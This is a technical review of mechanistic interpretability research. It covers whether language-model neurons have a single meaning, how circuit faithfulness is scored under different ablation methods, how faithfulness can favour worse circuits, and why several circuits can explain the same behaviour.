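SiLU works roughly as a gate that is open when g·x is large and positive. The second factor can have either sign, so an active neuron may add its output vector w or subtract it. (The John neuron subtracts it.) The two signs can serve different purposes, so the number of units with a single meaning depends on whether we count whole neurons or count each neuron's positive and negative poles separately. If each of a hundred neurons has one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative, all 200 poles have a single meaning even though no neuron does.

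Cammarata says that the 90% comes from preliminary audits and warns against taking it as a precise measurement. It depends on how far the auditor goes into a neuron's weak activations, how deep the layer is, and what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could call one job with offshoots or three jobs. The tools also make mistakes. One listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron that were actually places where the next word was "boat", which it missed because it looked only at the preceding text. When he examined some sets more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small. He writes that he included a single figure because early readers felt lost without one.

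*NeuronScope* (2026), a system of cooperating language-model agents, breaks a neuron's activating texts into simple conditions and groups them into clusters, each of which it treats as a separate thing to explain. In its example, one neuron has one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Cammarata would look for a reason why the two belong together. His favourite mechanism is that what a neuron detects grows outwards during training. One neuron, for example, detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but whether the resulting neuron has one job depends on the definition. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several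 of its examples still look to him like mixtures.

A broad label is legitimate if it excludes enough. The essay's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, long the standard illustration of a neuron with two unrelated jobs. Cammarata now thinks that it detects pointed, V-like shapes. The new label correctly covers fox faces and pool tables too, and according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The label has some content because it correctly rules out those last two cases. Without checks of that kind, an auditor can always reach "one main job" by choosing a vaguer word.

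#### Why 90% cannot be set against 1.7%

Readers of the essay compared the 90% with two older figures that it quotes. In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The same year, an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron received a 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

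The OpenAI project and the Qwen audit used different models and tools, and the first counted neurons while the second counts poles. The most important difference is in what they test. The OpenAI project graded labels by how well they predicted activations, whereas an auditor who finds one main job has judged that a neuron's strong activations belong together. A neuron can pass the second test and fail the first if its theme is clear but too broad to predict when the neuron will fire.

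Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, the model in the OpenAI project. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. The rate in the OpenAI project was 1.7%, and the network has not changed since, so most of the rise from 1.7% to 90% must come from better tools and a different criterion. Cleaner neurons in newer models account for at most about 20 points of the rise, assuming that Cammarata judged both models in the same way.

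#### Testing the labels on new text

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical paper, followed on November 10th. It replaces the overall judgement with tests of individual labels. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts that uses only some of its many MLP blocks for each token. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model then had to use.

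Using the descriptions, the judge predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, and in the baptism example a label ten times too broad scored higher than that. In a second, harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then inserted activations that the judge had simulated from the description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Unlike a correlation, this score depends on how well the description captures the part of a neuron's activity that matters to the output. In a third test, they wrote texts to fit a description, and these made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is evidence that the descriptions are precise, at least for texts that fit them very well.

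The descriptions work best on a neuron's extreme activations, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. To show that weaker activations matter little, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that most neurons have one function, or one whose effects far outweigh the rest, but accept that some have a mix of functions.

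It is doubtful how far this extends to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured what share of their neurons 23 open models have to keep. Tigges and colleagues had needed to keep 7.8%. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons for every token, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. In models like these, a description that holds only for the strongest few per cent of activations would leave out much of what the predictions depend on.

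Nanda's other concern, according to the Hindustan Times, is that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing, particularly when neurons act in combination. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, but that many of them usually have to be changed before the model gets the fact wrong. Correct labels for all those neurons would not show which of them can substitute for one another. If one neuron is labelled "Nobel" and another "Peace", the labels don't show whether the next layer responds to either one or only to both together.

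## How a circuit is scored, and when the score prefers the worse circuit

Unlike labels for single neurons, a circuit includes the connections along which components pass information to each other. To show that they have found the right circuit, researchers usually report its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output after they ablate everything outside it. The score depends heavily on the ablation method, and a worse circuit can score higher than a better one.

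### A circuit worked out by hand

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which analyses how GPT-2 small performs a name-completion task. In the paper's example sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives somebody a drink, and the model has to end the sentence with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. A simple way to do the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do something close to this.

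"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes an attention head's activation only along chosen routes through the model. This separates heads that write directly to the logits from heads that act through other heads. The 26 heads in the circuit fall into seven classes.

| Class | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|
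| Previous-token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", find the word after the first one and send the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, pass the signal on, so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
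| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the representation of each name through a head's weights and looked at which words the output promoted. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They skipped several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and did not work out how the induction heads' output becomes a signal about position. They also left the MLP layers in place. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer stops the model from doing the task, so the 26 heads are not a complete circuit in the sense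 used here.

The account makes a prediction that Wang and colleagues tested on new sentences. If the model picks "Mary" over "John" because "John" occurs twice, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on these examples.

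### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation over similar sentences containing three different names. An average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to work out for itself. Let F(C) be the average logit difference that remains when only circuit C runs normally, and F(M) the full model's. Wang and colleagues then defined three criteria, where C \ K means C without the components in K:

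- faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small;
- completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every subset K of C;
- minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K ∪ {v}))| is large.

The earlier model with output 4·max(a, b) shows why faithfulness needs the other two. On the clean prompt, where a = b = 1, a circuit consisting of head a alone scores 4, exactly like the model. Now remove a from both. The circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has b and scores 4, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete. Adding b makes it complete. Removing either head from the larger circuit changes nothing, which might suggest that it contains a superfluous part. The minimality test allows for this by removing b first, after which the loss of a costs all 4 points. (Completeness here concerns only which components the circuit includes. It doesn't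 require an explanation of what they do.)

The 26 heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so they reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1% of the original difference. Completeness is harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model still behaved similarly. But when they searched for subsets that would make the two differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference.

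They also scored a simpler circuit, without the negative and backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full 26-head circuit. But it was clearly less complete, because when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model performed much better. The simpler circuit's gap is probably small because it leaves out some heads that raise the logit difference and others that lower it, and these effects cancel. A researcher who chose by faithfulness alone would have picked the less complete circuit.

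### Turning the gap into a ratio

A gap of 0.46 means little without knowing how large the behaviour is. Later work therefore tends to use a normalised score with the same form as the restoration score for patching. If m is the logit difference and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated, then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 and the proposed circuit 3.1. Then f is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A value of 0 means the proposed circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the full model.

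The ratio can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out components that hold the right answer back, such as the negative name movers, it can favour that answer more strongly than the model does. Whether this counts in the circuit's favour depends on what the researcher wants. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore split faithfulness into two scores. Both use the circuits that a method finds at many sizes, where k is the share of the model's connections that a circuit keeps:

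CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for methods that find components that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for methods whose circuits behave like the model, including its weaknesses. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of connections to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. The table does the same for two invented methods at four sizes.

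| | f at k = 0 | f at k = 0.2 | f at k = 0.5 | f at k = 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.34 |

Method B wins on CPR because its medium-sized circuit exaggerates the behaviour, and it loses on CMD for the same reason.

Averaging over sizes saves researchers from having to agree on one, but it gives small circuits very little weight. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to 2% of connections and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards. Its CMD would still be only about 0.03, an excellent score. Yet many circuits that researchers study are about as small as the ones that recover nothing in this example. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program to prune GPT-2 small. After a short extra round of training, the program produced circuits for seven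 new behaviours, each with 290 to 700 connections, or about 1 to 2% of the model's roughly 32,000.

### Errors that cancel

Both f and F can also hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, the empty circuit has 0 on each, and the proposed circuit has 2 on one and 6 on the other. The circuit's scores are 0.5 and 1.5, which average to a perfect 1.0 even though it matches the model on neither prompt. The absolute value in CMD does not help if f is an average over prompts, because 1 − f is then 0.

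Taking the distance on each prompt before averaging would reveal the problem, since the circuit is off by 0.5 both times. Another remedy is to compare the full lists of next-token probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token i the probability p_i and the circuit gives it q_i, then

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence is 0 when the two lists of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so an error on one prompt cannot cancel an error on another. Khadka uses a normalised version, 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection.

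### What replaces the rest of the model

These formulas don't specify whether to replace the activations of components outside the circuit with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt (resampling). *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues (2024) as showing that this choice changes faithfulness scores.

A small example shows how large the change can be. Suppose a circuit consists of head a alone, and a = 1 on the current prompt. The model also has a head b, which the researcher ablates. The full logit difference is 4 in each of the three models below.

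| Logit difference | b on ordinary prompts | b set to zero | b set to its average | b from another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4ab | Always 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4ab² | 1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4ab | Always equal to a, which is 1 or −1 equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 or −4 |

In the top row, b supplies a constant that the model needs but that carries no information about the prompt. Zero ablation removes the constant and makes the circuit look useless. In the middle row, the average of b is 0, a value b never takes, so replacing b with its average does the same damage. Resampling avoids both problems, which is the argument for it in the MIB benchmark. But a realistic value can still be wrong for the current prompt. In the bottom row, b has to match a, and taking b from another sentence reverses the answer half the time.

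Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation but found the results noisy, so they used averages. Resampling also requires choosing the other prompts, which MIB fixes in advance because they partly define the task. If the other prompt in the name-completion task contains a randomly chosen name, the circuit has to rank "Mary" above that name, which is a different problem from ranking "Mary" above "John".

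### How well current methods score

The MIB benchmark covers four tasks (name completion, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives CMD for some of these methods and for several standard ones, on prompts that the teams could not see.

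| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, searching with averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, searching with resampling | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
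| Filtering out unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 | – | – |

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them one at a time. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients over a series of steps. The last two rows are competition entries. Nikankin and colleagues dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts, and Brunello and colleagues scored routes from input to output.

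The formula gives about 0.75, the random baseline, when circuits recover nothing until they keep more than half of all connections. The better methods do far better than that on the name task. GPT-2 small leaves little room for improvement, and the entrants reduced CMD there from 0.03 to 0.02. Results are much less consistent elsewhere, and methods that lead on one combination of task and model can do badly on another. Searching with resampled activations has an advantage partly because the test also uses resampling.

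CPR produced a different order. The strongest entry, by Mondorf and colleagues, combined several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.03. These two scores must come from different series of circuits, because |1 − f| is never smaller than f − 1, so the CMD of any one series is at least its CPR − 1. On average, the circuits with a CPR of 2.43 favour the right name more than twice as strongly as the model does, so we can learn little from them about how the model normally behaves.

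Faithfulness also seems a loose guide to which connections a model really uses, though the evidence comes from the only model here whose true circuit is known. The benchmark's creators trained this small model to do the name task through that circuit, so they can score how well each method ranks the true connections above the rest, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. EAP with averages scored 0.78 and EAP with resampling 0.73, even though resampling's CMD on GPT-2 small was about a tenth as large. EAP-IG scored 0.81 in the version shown above and 0.71 in another version that did equally well on GPT-2 small.

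### Choosing between circuits of equal size

If the score ranks circuits wrongly, a program that optimises it may return the wrong circuit, and a better search method will not help. Khadka guarded against this by checking that the circuits contained the heads named in earlier studies, that ablating them destroyed the behaviour, and that random circuits of the same size did not reproduce it. Geng and colleagues directly tested whether the score ranks circuits correctly.

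Each comparison was between circuits with the same number of connections (or, in one task, the same number of heads), so neither had a size advantage. For four tasks, the circuits came from published studies of ordinary language models. These tasks were name completion, Greater-Than (completing "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year), Docstring (continuing the documentation of a Python function) and Acronym (supplying the letters of an acronym). Ten more tasks used InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known mechanisms.

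Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness F was the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts. Its behavioural score Q was the share of another 100 prompts on which it gave the same answer as the model, or a valid year for Greater-Than. Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resampling, using activations from three other prompts each time, while they measured F with each type of ablation in turn. They call a pair of circuits misranked if

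Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that circuit B reproduces the answers better and circuit W has the higher faithfulness.

To test the score without involving any search method, they first edited the published circuits, replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. They then ran four automated search methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared the circuits these found. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which prunes connections one after another) and Edge-SP (which learns by gradient descent which connections to keep). The table shows the share of misranked pairs for the four tasks in ordinary language models.

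| Circuits compared | F with resampling | F with averages | F with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, name completion | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
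| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Under resampling, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs of automatically discovered circuits. The rates for edited circuits are probably lower because those circuits differ more from one another. On the name task, average Q fell from 99% after one edit to 48% after replacing three quarters of the connections, and it is easy to rank a working circuit above a broken one. Automatically discovered circuits usually differ much less.

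With zero ablation on Greater-Than, faithfulness picked the better circuit less than half the time. When it picked the worse one, that circuit gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often than the other, on average. Replacing KL with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities did not solve the problem. All three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of the 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits on these four tasks, counting each type of ablation separately.

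Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Components inside the circuit still receive input from ablated components outside it, as in the example where b has to match a. One circuit may score higher than another only because the replaced inputs disrupt it less. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs, each consisting of two automatically discovered circuits or of a discovered circuit and the reference circuit for its task. They restored some of the replaced inputs to their values in the intact model, leaving both circuits unchanged, and tried up to 50 combinations of inputs for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one combination made faithfulness favour the circuit with the higher Q, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the input groups was enough, typically 17 connections leading into one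 part of the model.

### How serious the misrankings are

Q, which this experiment uses to judge F, has the same weakness as F. It measures how a circuit behaves when resampled activations replace the rest of the model, so it also favours circuits that tolerate those replacements. When F uses resampling too, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in that F compares probabilities while Q counts matching answers. They can reasonably favour different circuits.

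Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49 on every prompt. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Q is 0% for the first circuit, which never matches the model's answer, and 100% for the second, which always does. But the KL divergence is 0.0008 for the first and 1.57 for the second. Geng and colleagues would call this pair misranked, although the circuit that scores as more faithful is the one that reproduces the model's indecision. They acknowledge that small changes near a tie can flip an answer, and argue that the important question is how much behaviour is lost in practice.

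Under resampling, the circuits in a misranked pair usually differ very little in Q. Among the discovered circuits, half of the misranked pairs differed by 0.67 percentage points or less. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, that is two answers in 300 on every task but Acronym. Some of these rankings would probably change with another 100 prompts. Of the 5,316 pairs compared, 959 were misranked, and only 36 of those differed by 5 points or more. The headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% therefore mainly shows that faithfulness cannot reliably rank circuits of nearly equal quality.

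The case against zero ablation is much stronger. In 21% of all pairs of edited circuits from the four ordinary tasks, it gave the higher score to a circuit that was worse by at least 5 points. Resampling did so in less than 1%. This comparison assumes that resampling is the right standard, because Geng and colleagues used it to measure Q. Even so, losses that large are hard to explain by sampling error.

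It is not clear that Q identifies better circuits for Docstring. The published circuit matched the model's answer only 34% of the time and the average Edge-SP circuit 37%, while the published circuits for the other three tasks matched it between 88% and almost 100% of the time. When the best available circuits for a task fail on nearly two thirds of prompts, a preference for one over another means little. The published Docstring circuit may be a poor account of the behaviour, or the evaluation may cut inputs that its heads need, in which case context distortion would also affect the measure used to compare the circuits.

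In three InterpBench tasks, every distinct circuit found by EAP-IG had a higher Q than the reference circuit built from the model's known mechanism, which itself scored between 97.8% and 99.4%. Faithfulness with zero ablation was higher for the reference circuit in all 85 comparisons. Geng and colleagues define the better circuit as the one with the higher Q, so they count all 85 as misrankings, even though faithfulness ranked the circuit based on the true mechanism higher. The reference circuits keep all outgoing connections of the components involved, so they contain many more connections than the mechanism's diagram. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and they limit their claim to behaviour. But the 85 cases show that a higher Q does not always mean a more accurate account of the computation.

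The restoration experiment supports context distortion as one cause of the misrankings, but 96 out of 100 overstates how much the distortion explains. Trying up to 50 combinations makes it easier to find one that reverses a close ranking. The check on new prompts rules out many lucky results, but it doesn't show that the restored inputs were special. Geng and colleagues did not compare their restorations with matched random ones or report how often the same procedure would turn a correct ranking into an incorrect one. If it did so just as often, the experiment would mainly show that rankings of similar circuits are fragile. Geng and colleagues also point out that the restored inputs may give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

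If 17 connections change which circuit looks better, they may carry part of the computation, and a complete circuit would then have to include the components that feed them. Or they may only keep the other components within their usual range, like the head that always outputs 1. Geng and colleagues suggest that discovery methods should record such dependencies explicitly and test whether their sources belong in the circuit.

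## Why several different circuits can explain the same behaviour

Geng and colleagues could compare thousands of pairs of circuits because repeated searches on the same task kept returning different ones. This can happen because the model has several routes to the same output and a search can succeed by finding just one. It can also happen because the tests are too weak to distinguish correct circuits from incorrect ones, or because the result depends on the researcher's choice of prompts and search method. The differences between circuits reflect something in the model only in the first case.

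### Backup components

The backup name movers in the name-completion task are one example of later components making up for an ablated head, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect in 2023. Let c be what a head contributes to the logit difference when the model runs normally, and r the extra amount that other components contribute once the head is gone. Ablating the head then gives

measured effect = c − r

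If a head contributes c = 3 points and later components make up r = 2.1 of them when it is ablated, the measured effect of ablation is only 0.9. A search that discards every component with an effect below 1 will leave the head out, even though it contributes a large part of the score on ordinary prompts. A researcher can measure c separately by ablating the head while holding all later components at their original activations. Both numbers are correct, because 0.9 is the net loss from removing the head and 3 is its contribution while it is present.

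*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so on Lewis's definition the breakage depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock gets there first, it pre-empts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later.

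Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of pre-emption. Researchers can find them by ablating the heads they already know about, then searching for components that now affect the behaviour. When a behaviour is overdetermined, researchers have no such starting point, because ablating any single component has little effect.

The effect need not be exactly zero, as it is in the max model, for a search to miss it. Suppose two neurons, a and b, are each either on (1) or off (0), and a later component computes

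B = σ(6a + 6b − 3)

With both neurons on, B is almost exactly 1. Switching off either one lowers it to 0.95, and switching off both lowers it to 0.05. The two separate effects add up to only about a tenth of the joint effect, so a search that tests one neuron at a time could easily discard both. Mueller therefore recommends switching components on as well as off, which would find both neurons here.

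When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, though a result from the same year comes close. Dutta and colleagues found that when Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer into the residual stream at once, each drawing on a different part of the text (as noted in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show that any one pathway would be enough alone.

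Redundancy also explains how a search can return different circuits for the same behaviour. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes each one unless doing so changes the output too much. If two connections can replace each other, it removes whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. Reversing the order reverses which one it keeps. Both resulting circuits are faithful, but they are incomplete because each lacks a connection that the model has. Two different circuits may therefore be parts of one larger circuit rather than rival explanations.

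### Steps that don't affect the output

Circuits for the same behaviour can also differ because researchers measure different effects. Mueller gives another example from philosophy, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, component A in a network may affect component B, and B may affect the output, even though ablating A leaves the output unchanged. A search that keeps only components whose ablation changes the output will leave out A, which is part of the explanation of B.

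Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists. It contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller searched again, using the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit ran from features for particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. It also contained features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the dataset's texts more than how the model continues a list. Including every such upstream step would soon make a circuit too large to read.

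### Many circuits that pass the same test

In a very small network, researchers can check every possible circuit instead of searching for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including

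(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

so to explain the network, they had to find out which formula it uses and which neurons carry out each step.

In one study, researchers deleted parts of a network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. Both formulas fitted, in 159 different ways altogether, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

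A single neuron can be read as computing different logical functions, depending on how high its activation must be to count as "true". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when both are 1, and either 0.4 or 0.6 when only one is 1, depending on which one. The neuron can be read as OR with a threshold of 0.2, as AND with a threshold of 0.8, and as a copy of one input with a threshold of 0.5. Three such neurons allow 27 combinations of readings, although some won't fit the next layer.

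Part of this ambiguity comes from requiring explanations to use logical operations. The neuron in the example computes a weighted sum, which all three readings simplify. The figure of 85 is also generous, because a circuit counted if it gave the right answers when run on its own, even if it had superfluous parts or the full network didn't rely on it. But Méloux and colleagues also report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

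The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to a formula from 8 to 3,700. (The medians exclude networks for which they found none.) Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four operations. Language models learn many different tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than their size suggests, but we can't tell from experiments this small which effect is stronger. In a somewhat larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed the test.

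Stricter tests can narrow the choice of circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in a series on choosing between circuits, examines a toy network in which several circuits score perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity. The post then applies the same interventions to everything outside the circuit. A circuit is incomplete if the rest of the network can restore the behaviour without it, and it is not independent of the rest if corrupting the rest destroys the behaviour. One set of components scored highest on both tests, but the tests could not distinguish between several ways of connecting those components.

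Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. Researchers who only want to predict or control a model might likewise accept several circuits. But unlike the two formulations, two circuits that predict the same ordinary outputs can give different predictions for what happens when a particular connection is cut, and an experiment can test these.

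### Mappings that are too flexible

The 159 matches used simple rules for reading activations as true or false. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that without limits on such rules, almost any network can match any algorithm, which makes causal abstraction uninformative.

XOR shows why. Suppose a layer merely copies the inputs, so that its activation is (x₁, x₂), and later layers do all the computing. Someone claims that the layer has already computed XOR, and tests this with the mapping

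(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ XOR x₂, x₂)

This mapping is reversible. The researcher replaces the first number with its value from another input, reverses the mapping, and lets the network continue. The output is always the XOR of the other input, as the claim predicts, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, even though the mapping computed the XOR and the layer did not. If the researcher swaps x₁ directly, without the mapping, the prediction is right for only half of all pairs of inputs.

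*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that non-linear mappings reached over 80% accuracy in models with random, untrained weights. A score that an untrained model can reach is not evidence that training produced the algorithm. The labels that Heap and colleagues obtained for random networks raise the same problem.

Most work on causal abstraction avoids the problem by allowing only linear mappings, which can't compute XOR from its two inputs. But this assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, so it misses any variable stored in another way. A possible compromise is to allow flexible mappings, fit the same kind to an untrained network, and count only the accuracy above that baseline. Hewitt and Liang's random labels provide a similar baseline for probes. Even with the untrained network as a baseline, a trained network might score higher only because it keeps its inputs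 in a form that is easier for the mapping to use.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers search for one using a sample of prompts, and another sample often gives a different circuit. They usually measure the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

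The Jaccard index, J, can be below 0.5 even when two circuits share more than half of their connections. If each circuit has 100 connections and 60 are in both, J is 60/140, or about 0.43, because it divides the shared connections by all the distinct connections in the two circuits.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the variation to the way EAP-IG scores connections. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. It multiplies the total change in an activation, a, by the average gradient, whereas their own method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step. With g_k as the gradient of the output with respect to a at step k, the scores are

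EAP-IG: (a_end − a_start) × average of g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

In an example with two steps, one activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first step and then stays at 1. Its gradient is 4 in the first step and 0 in the second, so it raises the output by 4. CEAP gives it a score of 4, but EAP-IG gives it 2. A second activation rises by 0.5 in each step with a constant gradient of 3, and both methods give it a score of 3. EAP-IG therefore ranks the second activation above the first, even though the first has the larger effect.

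Wu, Tonin and Cevher compared the methods on three tasks, using four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and searched for circuits with each sample. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

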